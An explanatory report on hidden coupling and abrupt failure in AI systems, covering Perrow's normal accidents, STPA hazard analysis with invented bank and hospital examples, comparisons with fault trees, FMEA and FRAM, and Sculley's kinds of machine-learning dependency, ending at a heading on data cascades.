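# Hidden coupling and sudden failure in AI systems and the organisations that run them

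## Coupling, shifted conditions and abrupt failure: the basic ideas

An AI system in use includes the model, the data that feeds it, the companies that supply its parts, the people who check its output and the targets those people work to. All of these depend on one another. Some of the dependencies are undocumented, and the people in charge learn of them only when the system stops working. Safety engineers and sociologists studied failures of this kind long before machine learning was in wide use, mostly in power stations, chemical plants, ships and spacecraft, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

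### An invented case

Suppose a bank screens 20,000 transfers an hour for fraud. A model gives each transfer a confidence score and clears it if the score is at least 0.90. The rest, about 1 percent or 200 an hour, go to a team of twelve people. Each person takes three minutes per case, so the team can review 240 cases an hour. The model passed every test before release. On two years of past transfers, it caught nearly all the fraud and seldom held up an honest customer.

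One of the model's inputs is the share of the bank's recent transfers that went to newly opened accounts. The engineers included it because fraud comes in bursts. On an ordinary day the share is about 4 percent. One morning a rival bank launches a savings account with a generous rate, and customers start moving their money into it. The share climbs to 8 percent. Every score drops a little, but nearly all honest transfers stay above 0.90, and the team, which now receives 220 cases an hour, keeps up. At 9 percent almost every score in the bank falls below 0.90. Transfers join the queue at more than 300 a minute, and the team can clear only four. Within six minutes the queue holds more cases than the team could decide in an eight-hour shift, including wages and house purchases.

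Two parts of a system are coupled when a change in one changes what the other does. The bank knew that the model's confidence and the team's workload were coupled, which is why it hired the team. A coupling is hidden when it is missing from the documents and expectations of the people responsible for the parts it joins. The bank's hidden coupling was between transfers. Through the shared input, one customer's move into savings made another customer's rent payment look doubtful. The engineers thought of that input as a clue to fraud, and the manager who set the size of the team assumed that doubtful cases turn up independently.

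The encyclopedia.com entry *Normal Accidents* describes Lake Peigneur in Louisiana, where a lake, an oil rig and a mine depended on one another and the people running them understood none of the relationships. The lake drained in seven hours. Nobody died, and the parties then blamed each other.

The bank's morning illustrates three more terms. Shifted conditions are inputs, load, behaviour or surroundings that differ from those under which people built and tested the system; the two years of test data contained no rush of honest savers. The margin is the distance between the system's present operating state and the point at which it stops working. The manager knew of one margin, the spare capacity of 40 cases an hour. Nobody had measured the other, the five percentage points between the usual share of new accounts and the share at which the scores fell below the line. An abrupt failure is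 a large loss of function after a small further change in conditions. The bank stopped when the share of new accounts rose by a fifth percentage point, after the first four had caused no visible harm.

### Perrow's two axes

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, offered the best-known way of sorting systems by how such surprises arise and spread. He published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) had grown out of a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

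His first axis concerns interactions. In a linear interaction, one part affects another in the expected order of production, or at least in plain view. For example, a crane operator who sees the cable fail above a boiler knows what will happen next. Complex interactions occur through side branches, feedback loops or physical closeness. Perrow uses the term "interactive complexity" for parts that can affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot readily follow. Extracts from the book's 1999 edition, collected in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), describe a tanker that grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to lie where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, leaked around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the burning oil, which spread it. No designer had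 planned a connection between the oil tank and the engine room, and the crew had no way of knowing that a slight jar had created one.

The second axis is coupling, which can be tight or loose. A tightly coupled process has little time, slack or room for substitution, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. The process cannot be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. Any buffers or substitutes must be designed in. In a loosely coupled process, people can delay steps, reorder them or improvise, and they often find substitutes that nobody planned.

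Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) gives examples for all four combinations:

- An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled. A fault in the middle does not combine in some unexpected way with a fault near the end, and work can usually wait.
- A dam is linear and tightly coupled. Everyone can understand how it fails, but nobody can isolate the part that failed from the rest.
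- A university is complex and loosely coupled. Unexpected interactions are common there (and welcome), but another teacher can take the class and a dean can put off or reverse a bad decision.
- A nuclear or chemical plant is complex and tightly coupled. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, so trouble can surface some distance from where it began, and the reactions do not pause while operators work out why.

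These are matters of degree. Perrow insisted that linear interactions predominate even in the most complex systems. He also held that designers can move a system along both axes, as when air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible. The axes have no units, and Perrow placed systems on them by judgement. The axes may also not be independent. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that tightly coupled design itself leads to interactive complexity. The dam suggests that this is not always so, but the warning is fair for software, where adding another connection takes almost no effort.

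Where AI falls on the chart depends on the date and on the installation. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) classed AI as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems then fed one model's output into another. They expected future models to move towards the nuclear plant's position on the chart. Their observation about loose coupling dates from early 2023 and needs checking before it is applied to a present-day system. Their point about complexity is less dated. Older translation software worked in separate steps, so engineers could check the output of each one, whereas a single network that does the whole job has no such checkpoints.

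### What "normal" means

Perrow called an accident "normal" if the character of the system makes it unavoidable sooner or later, even if it is very rare. As he put it, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." In such an accident everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact in a way that nobody foresaw. Tight coupling then turns the interaction into a cascade, in which each failed part adds load to the next or removes support from it.

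Three Mile Island was his model case. According to *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed there. Three of them had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one failure alone, but together the four produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse, and more than half of the core melted.

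Perrow used the term "normal accident" more narrowly than it is popularly used. He denied that Chernobyl and Fukushima were normal accidents, since in his view management failures caused them and complexity and coupling only contributed. Bianchi and colleagues nevertheless present Chernobyl as a disaster that unfolded much as he had described. The distinction matters in practice because, if managers ignored a warning, somebody already knew about the danger, and a better diagram of the plant would not have been the main remedy. Whether any accident is inevitable is a separate dispute, in which Dulac and colleagues find Perrow too pessimistic.

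### Sound parts, failing system

Perrow's scheme requires something to break first, but nothing broke in the invented bank. The model referred doubtful cases, as its specification required; the queue held each transfer until a person had made a decision on it; and the team worked at its stated speed. Each specification described one part under assumed conditions, and none covered what would happen if every case became doubtful in the same hour.

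Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* separates accidents caused by a failed component from accidents caused by interactions between components that have not failed. Her example of the second type is the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost when its software mistook sensor noise for touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The software met its requirements. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, although a single component can be reliable. An engineer can establish that a valve opens on command 99,999 times in 100,000, but whether the valve is safe depends on what it is connected to, so its safety can't be judged in isolation. Likewise, guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket led to the loss of the first Ariane 5.

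In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy, benchmark results, robustness to altered inputs and scores for fairness or alignment describe an AI model, which is only one component of a system. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model separates two classes.) They consider such properties necessary but not enough to establish that the system is safe. They reason from past disasters and do not measure how often models with good scores are part of unsafe systems. In one of their examples, a health-care model used the cost of past treatment as a stand-in for how ill patients were. Because Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. Such a model can direct care to the wrong people even if it predicts cost very well.

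The bank example adds a second reason. Accuracy is an average over cases, so it leaves out their timing. One model might refer 1 percent of transfers every day, while another refers none for 361 days and all of them on the other four. Both refer about 1 percent over the year, and their accuracy can be identical. But the first model gives a team of twelve steady work, while the second brings the bank to a stop on each of those four days.

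### Two curves

The difference between gradual and abrupt decline is easiest to see on a graph with the size of the disturbance on the horizontal axis and the system's performance on the vertical axis. For the bank, the disturbance is the share of transfers that go to new accounts, and performance is the share of transfers that go through without joining a growing backlog.

As the share of transfers going to new accounts rises, the curve for the bank described above stays flat from 4 percent to 8 percent and falls almost to zero at 9. If the shared input were removed, and the model judged each transfer separately and referred a quarter of those to new accounts, the team would still get 200 cases an hour on an ordinary day. At 8 percent it would get 400 and decide 240, so 160 an hour, or 0.8 percent of all transfers, would have to wait. At 9 percent about 1 percent would wait, and even at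 40 percent some 91 percent of transfers would still go through, so this second curve slopes gradually. If the team also took wages and house purchases first, the bank would have what engineers call graceful degradation, which means that a system loses function in proportion to the disturbance and keeps its most important functions longest.

At 8 percent, the bank with the cliff is doing slightly better than the bank with the slope. Anyone who compares them on ordinary or mildly bad days will prefer the bank with the cliff, even though it is about to stop. The bank with the slope also produces small losses early, which staff can notice and act on, while the bank with the cliff produces hardly any.

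Recovery also differs. Suppose the rush lasts one hour and the share then drops back to its normal 4 percent. The bank with the cliff still has nearly 19,800 transfers waiting. Its team has spare capacity for 40 an hour, so clearing them will take almost 500 hours unless somebody thinks to run the model over the queue again.

Many systems decline gradually. A model that forecasts shoe sales will typically get a little worse each season as tastes change, until someone retrains it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) lists nonlinearity, feedback loops and cascading effects among the traits that AI systems increasingly exhibit. These traits are a good reason to look for abrupt failure, but they do not establish that a particular system is prone to it. Famous accidents are poor evidence too. *Accidents, Normal* notes that investigators find conditions A and B after an accident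 and blame them, while no one investigates the plants that had A and B and no accident. Abruptness therefore has to be shown for each system, either by measuring performance at several levels of disturbance or by identifying a quantified mechanism, such as a fixed threshold that a shared input causes all cases to cross at once.

### Where couplings hide, and the order of work

Kroll and colleagues count data pipelines, procurement, review procedures and incentives as parts of an AI system along with the model, and hidden couplings can occur in any of these. It helps to search four places separately, because different people know about each.

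The first place to look for hidden coupling is in data and models, where the bank's shared input was. The next is shared suppliers. If five banks buy the same fraud model, all five may hold their customers' transfers on the same morning, and no one could have predicted this from a single bank's records. Human supervision depends on staff numbers, time, information and attention, all of which can run short just when supervision is needed. Incentives are the hardest to see on a diagram. For example, a manager with a cost target sees that a team of twelve is idle for a sixth of its time and cuts two posts. The remaining ten people can decide exactly 200 cases an hour, so the ordinary load now takes all their capacity, but the bank's daily figures look better than before.

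The work starts with a drawing of the system that shows who or what controls each process and on what information (engineers call it a control structure), and a list of the states that could lead to a loss. The search of the four places needs the drawing to set its boundary. The people responsible then use what they find to calculate where decline might turn abrupt, and check the calculation with tests under changed conditions. The results show them which couplings are worth the expense of loosening and where they need a way to limit the damage instead. They need to monitor the remaining margins for as long as the system runs, because suppliers, staff and targets change, and incidents will reveal couplings that the drawing missed.

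## Drawing the system and analysing its hazards

The Mars lander in Leveson's example crashed although its software met its requirements. In the early 2000s she built a general model of accidents around cases like that one and named it STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Thomas (2020), an MIT engineer who co-wrote the handbook for her method, reduces the model to the claim that safety is a control problem. On this view, an accident happens because nobody enforced a limit the system had to stay within. A part may also have broken, but analysts mainly want to know why the limit wasn't enforced.

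Control here includes both what a thermostat does to a room and what a regulator does to a hospital. A controller takes control actions that affect a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a process model, which is its current picture of the process (a person's beliefs or a program's stored values), and a control algorithm, which is its rule for choosing an action given that picture.

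Thomas (2024) applies this loop to the lander. False signals from the legs changed the software's process model to "on the ground" while the craft was still in the air. The control algorithm then switched off the engines, which would have been correct for a craft on the ground. According to slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, this software should not have been running at that moment. Engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. Their decision about computing load was therefore coupled to the descent engines, which they presumably weren't thinking about when they made it.

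Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and an adequate model of it. He applies the list to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe judges that AI systems played a central role. Of the four requirements, the system met only the ability to act. It took in illegitimate inputs, had no model of what a false accusation does to a family, and had no safeguards among its goals.

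STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies STAMP to a particular system before anything has gone wrong. A related method, CAST, is used for investigations afterwards. STPA has four steps, which are easiest to follow through an example.

### The four steps in an invented hospital

Suppose an 800-bed hospital uses a model that scores every patient once an hour from pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and laboratory results. When a score passes a threshold, the software alerts a nurse, who goes to the bedside, decides whether to call a doctor and closes the alert with a code. A vendor supplies the model and retrains it every three months on past alerts and their closing codes. After complaints about false alarms, a manager set a quota of 50 alerts a day, and the software adjusts the threshold to meet that quota. On an ordinary day, 20 patients deteriorate. The model flags 19 of them,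 along with 31 patients who turn out to be stable.

Analysts begin with the losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. One loss here is a patient's death or lasting injury that earlier treatment would have prevented. The analysts then write down the hazards, the states of the system that lead to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable:

- H1: a deteriorating patient goes more than 30 minutes without a bedside check.
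- H2: nurses spend so long on needless checks that other patients miss their care.

The wording of both hazards leaves out the model. H1 is equally dangerous whichever part of the system causes it, and this wording lets designers remove it by any means. Negating each hazard gives a constraint, such as "every deteriorating patient gets a bedside check within 30 minutes".

The list of losses can be longer than engineers expect. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) analysed a real Dutch system, similar to this hospital's model, that was being developed to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Besides death and injury, they listed lost time, damage to the physician's reputation and loss of patient privacy.

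The second step is to draw the control structure. On paper this is a set of boxes, with the most authority at the top, control actions as arrows pointing down and feedback as arrows pointing up. The same information fits in a table:

| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Sets the alert quota | Alert software | Monthly report: alerts per day, share closed within 30 minutes |
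| Vendor | Installs a retrained model | Model | Past alerts with their closing codes |
| Model and alert software | Sends an alert | Nurses | Vital signs, laboratory results, number of alerts so far that day |
| Nurses | Check the patient, call a doctor, close the alert | Patient | What they see at the bedside |

Many technical teams would draw only the model and the people who receive its alerts. In *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) asked staff in financial organisations, and at the one outside company those organisations all relied on, to draw how they ran their machine-learning models. The resulting map covered building, installing and monitoring a model, but left out most of the setting where people used its output. The omission partly reflects the question, which was about running models, but a team that already has such a map may well mistake it for a drawing of the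 whole system.

In step three, analysts go through every control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard in four ways: nobody gives it, somebody gives it wrongly, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. For three of the hospital's control actions, the result might look like this:

| Control action | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong time or order | Too short or too long |
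|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an alert | A deteriorating patient's score stays under the threshold (H1) | A nurse leaves a sick patient to check a stable one (H2) | The alert arrives after the patient has collapsed (H1) | The alert vanishes at the change of shift, unanswered (H1) |
| Install a retrained model | The old model stays in use after the wards change their monitors (H1) | The new model ranks some deteriorating patients lower than the old one did (H1) | The new model arrives before anyone has told the nurses what changed (H1, H2) | Installation stops halfway, and a patient's score changes on moving ward (H1) |
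| Set the quota | Nurses get more alerts than they can answer (H1, H2) | The quota is lower than the number of patients deteriorating (H1) | The manager raises the quota after an outbreak has peaked (H1) | A summer quota stays in force all winter (H1) |

The grid makes it harder to skip a case. Analysts do not yet ask how likely each case is or whether a safeguard already exists. Some cells may stay empty. For example, "too long" means little for an instantaneous action.

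The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. Analysts call these explanations loss scenarios. In this hospital, two of these scenarios contain couplings that nobody could have found in a drawing of only the model and the nurses.

The quota can be too low. If 80 patients deteriorate in one day during a flu outbreak, the software still sends only 50 alerts. Of these, 36 concern deteriorating patients and 14 concern stable ones, so 44 deteriorating patients get none. Because the quota replaced a fixed threshold, whether a patient gets an alert now depends on how ill the other 799 are. No clinician would have asked for that. The manager can't see the problem either, because her report shows 50 alerts a day during the outbreak, as in any other week.

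The other coupling runs through the vendor. When wards are short of staff, nurses close some alerts from the desk with the code "patient stable". The vendor's training process treats that code as proof of a false alarm, so the retrained model gives lower scores to patients like those nobody visited. A staff shortage in January therefore changes who gets an alert in April, even on wards that had plenty of nurses. Meanwhile, the manager's report improves because an alert closed from the desk counts as closed within 30 minutes.

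Both scenarios also reveal a missing arrow in the control structure, since nobody receives a count of the patients who deteriorated without an alert. The analysts can now write three requirements. Alerts closed without a visit must have a separate code, and the vendor must leave them out of the training data. The vendor and the manager must receive the count of missed patients every week. Reaching the quota must bring in more nurses instead of raising the threshold.

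### Fault trees, FMEA and FRAM

STPA is a newer method of hazard analysis than fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the middle of the twentieth century. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, developed the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) at about the same time as Leveson was developing STPA. The four methods divide a system differently, and this largely determines what an analyst finds with each.

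| Method | Unit of analysis | What analysts find with it | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | One unwanted event and the failures that combine to cause it | Sufficient combinations of failures, and their probability if the inputs are right | Dependencies that nobody put in the tree |
| FMEA | A component, function or process step | The ways each one can fail, in order of priority | Combinations, and harm from parts that work as specified |
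| STPA | A control action and its feedback | Unsafe commands, missing feedback, wrong process models | Likelihood, and anything outside the drawing |
| FRAM | A function, meaning something that people or machines do in daily work | Ordinary variations that reinforce one another | Likelihood, and often who has the authority to change things |

A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works down through its causes. Under an AND gate all the causes must occur, and under an OR gate any one is enough. In the hospital, a deteriorating patient can be missed only if two safeguards fail together:

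```
Deteriorating patient gets no timely check
└─ AND
   ├─ The model sends no alert               10%
   └─ The nurses' routine round is no help   10%
```

In the year's records, each safeguard failed about 10 percent of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that both fail for 1 percent of the 7,900 patients who deteriorate in a year, or 79 patients.

But 10 percent is an average over two kinds of day. On each of 355 ordinary days, 20 patients deteriorate and each safeguard misses 5 percent of them. On each of ten outbreak days, 80 patients deteriorate. The quota leaves 55 percent of them without an alert, and the nurses are so rushed that their rounds also miss 55 percent. If the two safeguards fail independently within each kind of day, together they miss about 18 patients a year on ordinary days and 242 on outbreak days. The total of 260 is more than three times the tree's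 figure.

Both failure rates in the tree were correct, but multiplying them was a mistake because the failures were not independent. An analyst who knew about the outbreaks could add them to the tree as a common cause and get the right answer, but nothing in the procedure would prompt anyone to check the quota. Kroll and colleagues describe the same habit in industry, where organisations multiply small component probabilities, sometimes relying on a manufacturer's claims, and then ignore the risk because the result is tiny.

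In an FMEA, analysts list the functions of each part, the ways each can fail, and the effects and causes of each failure. They then rate severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number. An alert screen that freezes might get 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 3 for detection, giving 54. This is a good way to decide which screens to replace, but the outbreak would probably not appear in the table, because the model, the software and the nurses all work as specified. The slides from INCOSE show the same distinction with two overlapping circles, one for scenarios that involve failures and one for unsafe scenarios. They place FMEA with failures that are not unsafe, and STPA with unsafe scenarios in which nothing has failed. This is a little unfair to FMEA, since many of the failures in its tables are dangerous.

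FRAM analysts describe each function by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and available time. They then ask how much each function varies on a normal day and what happens when several vary together. In the hospital, the laboratory is sometimes an hour late, nurses sometimes enter vital signs in batches, and the model sometimes scores a patient just before new values arrive. Each of these is routine, but when all three coincide, the model is using data that are several hours old. STPA analysts could find the same scenario by asking why an alert might come late, but they would have to think of the combination themselves. A FRAM analysis is harder to turn into requirements than an STPA one, because a drawing of functions doesn't have to show who is in charge of what.

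### What analysts found when they applied the methods to AI

Dobbe's chapter takes seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* and applies them to AI. Two of them separate reliability from safety, once for systems in general and once for software. The others hold that:

- accidents involve the whole arrangement of people, technology and institutions, which a chain of events describes badly;
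- probabilities may not be the best way to understand or communicate risk;
- operators' errors come from the conditions they work in;
- systems drift towards higher risk in predictable ways;
- blame gets in the way of safety.

He supports them with known cases but does not test them. He also cautions that it would be naive to expect the methods to transfer to AI without difficulty.

FMEA and STPA were still unfamiliar to many people in the industry when Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. The practitioners' work included assessing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewers introduced both methods and asked for first reactions. Participants welcomed the structure, and several liked that STPA starts from losses. A product manager thought both methods were "so far from where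 our engineering culture is at", and participants wanted concrete evidence of what STPA delivers before they would try it. One research scientist said it is hard in machine learning to get anyone to write down a model of the entire system. Participants formed these impressions during interviews of about an hour, which left too little time to discuss loss scenarios properly.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) compared FMEA and STPA directly by applying both to software that generates images from text. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who build or evaluate such models, and analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters, and use by an artist. Each analysis of a stage took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. For the training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA 22 unsafe control actions.

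Some hazards appeared in both lists, such as a filter meant to remove foreign words that also removes new English ones, which often come from marginalised groups. Only the STPA list included trouble between teams, such as the responsible-AI team giving the product team its filtering requirements too late to act on. An FMEA of filtering steps has no row for this delay, because the team that causes it is not a step. The lists were equally long, but that means little because the analysts brainstormed both and stopped when they saw fit. The same person also led both analyses, so ideas could have passed from one to the other. But the two methods examine different units, so one would expect them to find different kinds of hazard. The hospital's quota is the same sort of coupling as the one between these teams.

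*From Silos to Systems* gives more detail on what AI adds. The analysts applied STPA to the sepsis warning, to an insulin pump controlled by reinforcement learning (a model that learns by trial and reward) and to image generation for storyboards, and drew nine control structures. Their access ranged from one preliminary meeting and a published article for the sepsis model to monthly meetings over eight months for the pump. They had to reinterpret the first step of STPA substantially, widening the losses to include social harms and drawing boundaries around the processes of building and using a model instead of around the model itself. The third step, listing unsafe control actions, needed little change. They considered one recurring group of loss scenarios peculiar to AI, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system does faster than anyone adjusts the safeguards. Feedback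 was also often missing between the people who prepare data and the people who train models on it.

There is less work on the most capable general-purpose models, and it is more recent. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the leading developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. He applied all four steps of STPA to a published safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company, and identified technical, human, operational and organisational causes of loss that the argument had not spelled out. He worked from that published description and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

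Mylius also hopes that language models can take over some of the labour, because STPA divides the analysis into small, traceable tasks. A tool that does this needs analysis too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted tool for hazard analysis. The controllers are the language model, the software that checks its output, a voting procedure, the step that releases reports and the engineer on call. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered description of the target system that steered the whole analysis. A hospital that used such a tool would have to add the tool's supplier to its drawing.

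### Where to draw the boundary

The hospital's drawing stops at the manager, but it could extend further. She may have set the quota because a ministry publishes figures on staff workload. The vendor may buy its computing from a company that decides when retraining can run. Several practitioners interviewed by Rismani and colleagues saw deciding where to stop as a serious problem, and one wondered how anybody could draw a control structure for ecological harm.

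Dobbe would include the conditions related to accidents that the designers have some control over. For software that predicts crime, he would include the police practices that produce the data, since making more arrests in one district creates records that lead to officers being sent back there. This rule is useful, but it leaves out conditions such as a ministry's targets, which a hospital can't control but may still suffer from. The analysis should at least list these as surroundings that can turn unfavourable. Dobbe recognises that designers won't control everything and assigns the rest to institutions such as regulators.

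Drawing several smaller boundaries also helps. For the image generator, Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague to analyse, because people could use it for anything. They instead analysed how people make and publish one particular output, where somebody chooses the prompt and somebody decides to publish. Shared control actions and feedback connect the separate drawings, so a hazard in one can still lead to a loss in another.

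Analysts draw the system largely from what the people responsible for it tell them, but a hidden coupling is one that those people don't expect. If nobody mentions that the vendor trains on closing codes, the drawing will lack that arrow, and the analysts can still complete all four steps. They therefore need sources other than interviews, such as contracts, invoices, network logs and a day spent watching the nurses close alerts.

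### A controller that nobody specified

STPA assumes that a controller has a control algorithm that analysts can examine, but the hospital's model has no written one. The vendor specified the training data and a measure of success, and the training process produced the rest. Analysts can write "the new model ranks some deteriorating patients lower", but they cannot tell from any document which patients. Participants in the 2022 interviews said it was hard to create a control structure for a machine-learning model, and developers in the 2024 case studies reported they could see little of what their models had learned and control even less.

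Defenders of the method reply that analysts can use it without looking inside the model. Mylius points out that hazards can arise from events and interactions in the system around a model, whatever happens within it. Dobbe, citing earlier work with Deborah Raji, says that people should expect models to fail and should scrutinise the measures that take over when they do. His example is the fatal crash of a Tesla in Florida in 2016. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's automation was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path, and that it let the driver disengage for long periods. Dobbe concludes that the manufacturer must either enable the vision system to detect such foreseeable scenes or restrict it to situations in which its errors can't create a hazard. The manufacturer could impose that restriction without knowing why the system missed the truck.

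This reply has a good precedent, since STPA has always included human controllers, such as nurses, who have no specification either. But nurses differ from one another, while the same model runs on every ward and can make the same mistake on all of them at once. Treating the model as a box that may produce any output also makes the list of unsafe actions long, and only testing can show which of them deserve attention.

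Even the model's place in the drawing can change. In the sepsis case, Rismani and colleagues noted that if a hospital makes the warning system mandatory, the system constrains physicians' decisions and in effect becomes their controller. Management can make the system mandatory with a memo, without changing the software, so the drawing needs a date and someone to update it after every change of policy or model.

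### How much evidence there is

None of the AI studies above measured accidents. They counted failure modes, unsafe actions and scenarios, and an analyst can list many scenarios that would never have happened. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* states that systems-theoretic analysis is held back by its cost, not its value. The practitioners who asked for proof in 2022 would have disputed the claim about its value.

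The most encouraging figure comes from Google, where, according to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months on an STPA of a service's reliability identified defects. Doing this work at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The people who made this judgement already knew about the incidents, and one of the two people who wrote Google's account also co-wrote the STPA handbook. The case is fair evidence that STPA need not be prohibitively expensive, but weaker evidence about how many accidents it prevents.

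The results also depend on the analysts' skill, so two teams could analyse the same hospital and produce different lists of loss scenarios. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for these scenarios, partly because new practitioners may get stuck at that step and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. Mylius answers the charge of subjectivity by arguing that, for advanced AI, data are scarce and the possible harm is severe, so structured expert judgement may be the best method available. That is reasonable for events without precedent, but the hospital has 7,900 deteriorating patients a year, so it can and should count how many its safeguards miss.

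In reply to concerns about the effort involved, he says that it should be in proportion to the possible harm, that analysts can concentrate on the losses they care about most, and that much of the drawing can be reused for the next product. He also argues that reviewers can hardly check an unstructured workshop for completeness, whereas with STPA they can trace every scenario back to a hazard and a loss. They can, but the tracing covers only what is in the drawing, so a reviewer who finds every cell of the grid filled in may trust the analysis more than it deserves.

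Better tests are possible. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists a blind study by EPRI, the US Electric Power Research Institute, that applied several methods to a nuclear plant's coolant-injection system to see which could identify an accident. Researchers could run the same kind of study on a documented AI incident, using analysts who had not heard of it. A hospital can run a slower version by dating its list of loss scenarios and checking after each incident whether the scenario was already on the list. If incidents are repeatedly not on the list, the drawing is incomplete.

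## Finding dependencies in data and models

Data dependencies are easy to leave out of a system diagram. Build tools can list the calls one program makes to another, but few tools will show that a model has learned to rely on a column that another department fills in, so engineers can build long chains of data dependencies without meaning to. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, who were engineers at Google, made this comparison in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), which expanded a workshop paper from the year before. Their names for the different kinds of dependency are still in use.

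### Sculley's kinds of dependency

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" sums up entanglement as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns to use its inputs in combination, so a change in one input alters the best use of all the others.

Suppose an insurer has three models, A, B and C, that sort photographs of crashed cars into "repair" and "write off", and a final model that has learned to give the majority answer. On 1,000 test photographs, A, B and C each get 100 wrong, but no two get the same photograph wrong, so the final model makes no mistakes. A's team then retrains it on more photographs and cuts its errors from 100 to 60. But the new photographs come from the supplier that B's team uses, and all 60 remaining errors are on photographs that B also gets wrong. The majority answer is now wrong on those 60 photographs, so the insurer's error rate rises from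 zero to 6 percent even though A has improved.

Retraining the final model would not help. When A and B both disagree with C, they are right 100 times and wrong 60 times, so using their answer is still the best rule, provided the errors fall equally on both kinds of car.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can make the whole system worse. They studied a system that a self-driving car might use, in which one model estimated depth from a pair of camera images and others used the estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers switched to a depth model with a lower error (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors, but one car detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new depth model was better at close range but worse at a distance, and most of the cars were fairly far away. Perfect depth information would have raised the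 score to 68.06, so better depth estimates can still help the detector.

The researchers scored pedestrian detection only on people within 20 metres, where the new depth model's estimates were better, but one detector's score still fell from 34.42 to 27.64. They suspected that the cause was the distant pedestrians in its training data, whose shapes had become noisier. When they removed those pedestrians from the training data, the detector scored higher with the new depth model than with the old one.

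A correction cascade is a stack of models, each of which corrects the one below. The term does not mean a spreading failure here. Suppose the insurer has a model that estimates repair costs for cars and wants estimates for vans. The quick solution is a small model that takes the car estimate and learns to add £400, because the car model underestimates large vehicles by that amount. Another model, for electric vans, adds £900 to the van estimate. If the car team now fixes the underestimate, every van and electric-van estimate becomes £400 too high. The team may therefore leave the fault alone, which Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock. They recommend either teaching the first model to distinguish the cases or building a separate model.

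Undeclared consumers are people or programs that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. For example, the insurer's write-off model saves its scores to a log, and the finance department starts using them to decide how much money to set aside for claims. When the model's team recalibrates the scores, the amount set aside changes even though the claims have not.

An unstable data dependency is an input whose behaviour changes over time, often because it comes from another model or another team. Suppose the insurer buys an index of garage labour rates that overstates city rates by 10 percent, and its cost model has learned to allow for this. If the supplier corrects the index without telling anyone, the model's labour estimates for cities become about a tenth too low. Engineers can guard against this by using a frozen copy of the input until they have checked the new version, but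 the copy goes out of date. Sculley and colleagues also warn about inputs that barely improve a model. In their example, a model uses both old and new product numbers. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, but the model still depends on them for some products.

Feedback loops can be direct or hidden. The hospital model retrained on the closing codes of its own alerts is in a direct loop. In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other through the outside world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. A change in the first alters what visitors click on, and the second learns from those clicks. Such a loop settles or grows depending on how strongly each round amplifies the one before. Loops are harder to notice when the models are rarely updated, because the effects build up slowly.

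Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and gave no figures for how common each kind is.

### Data cascades

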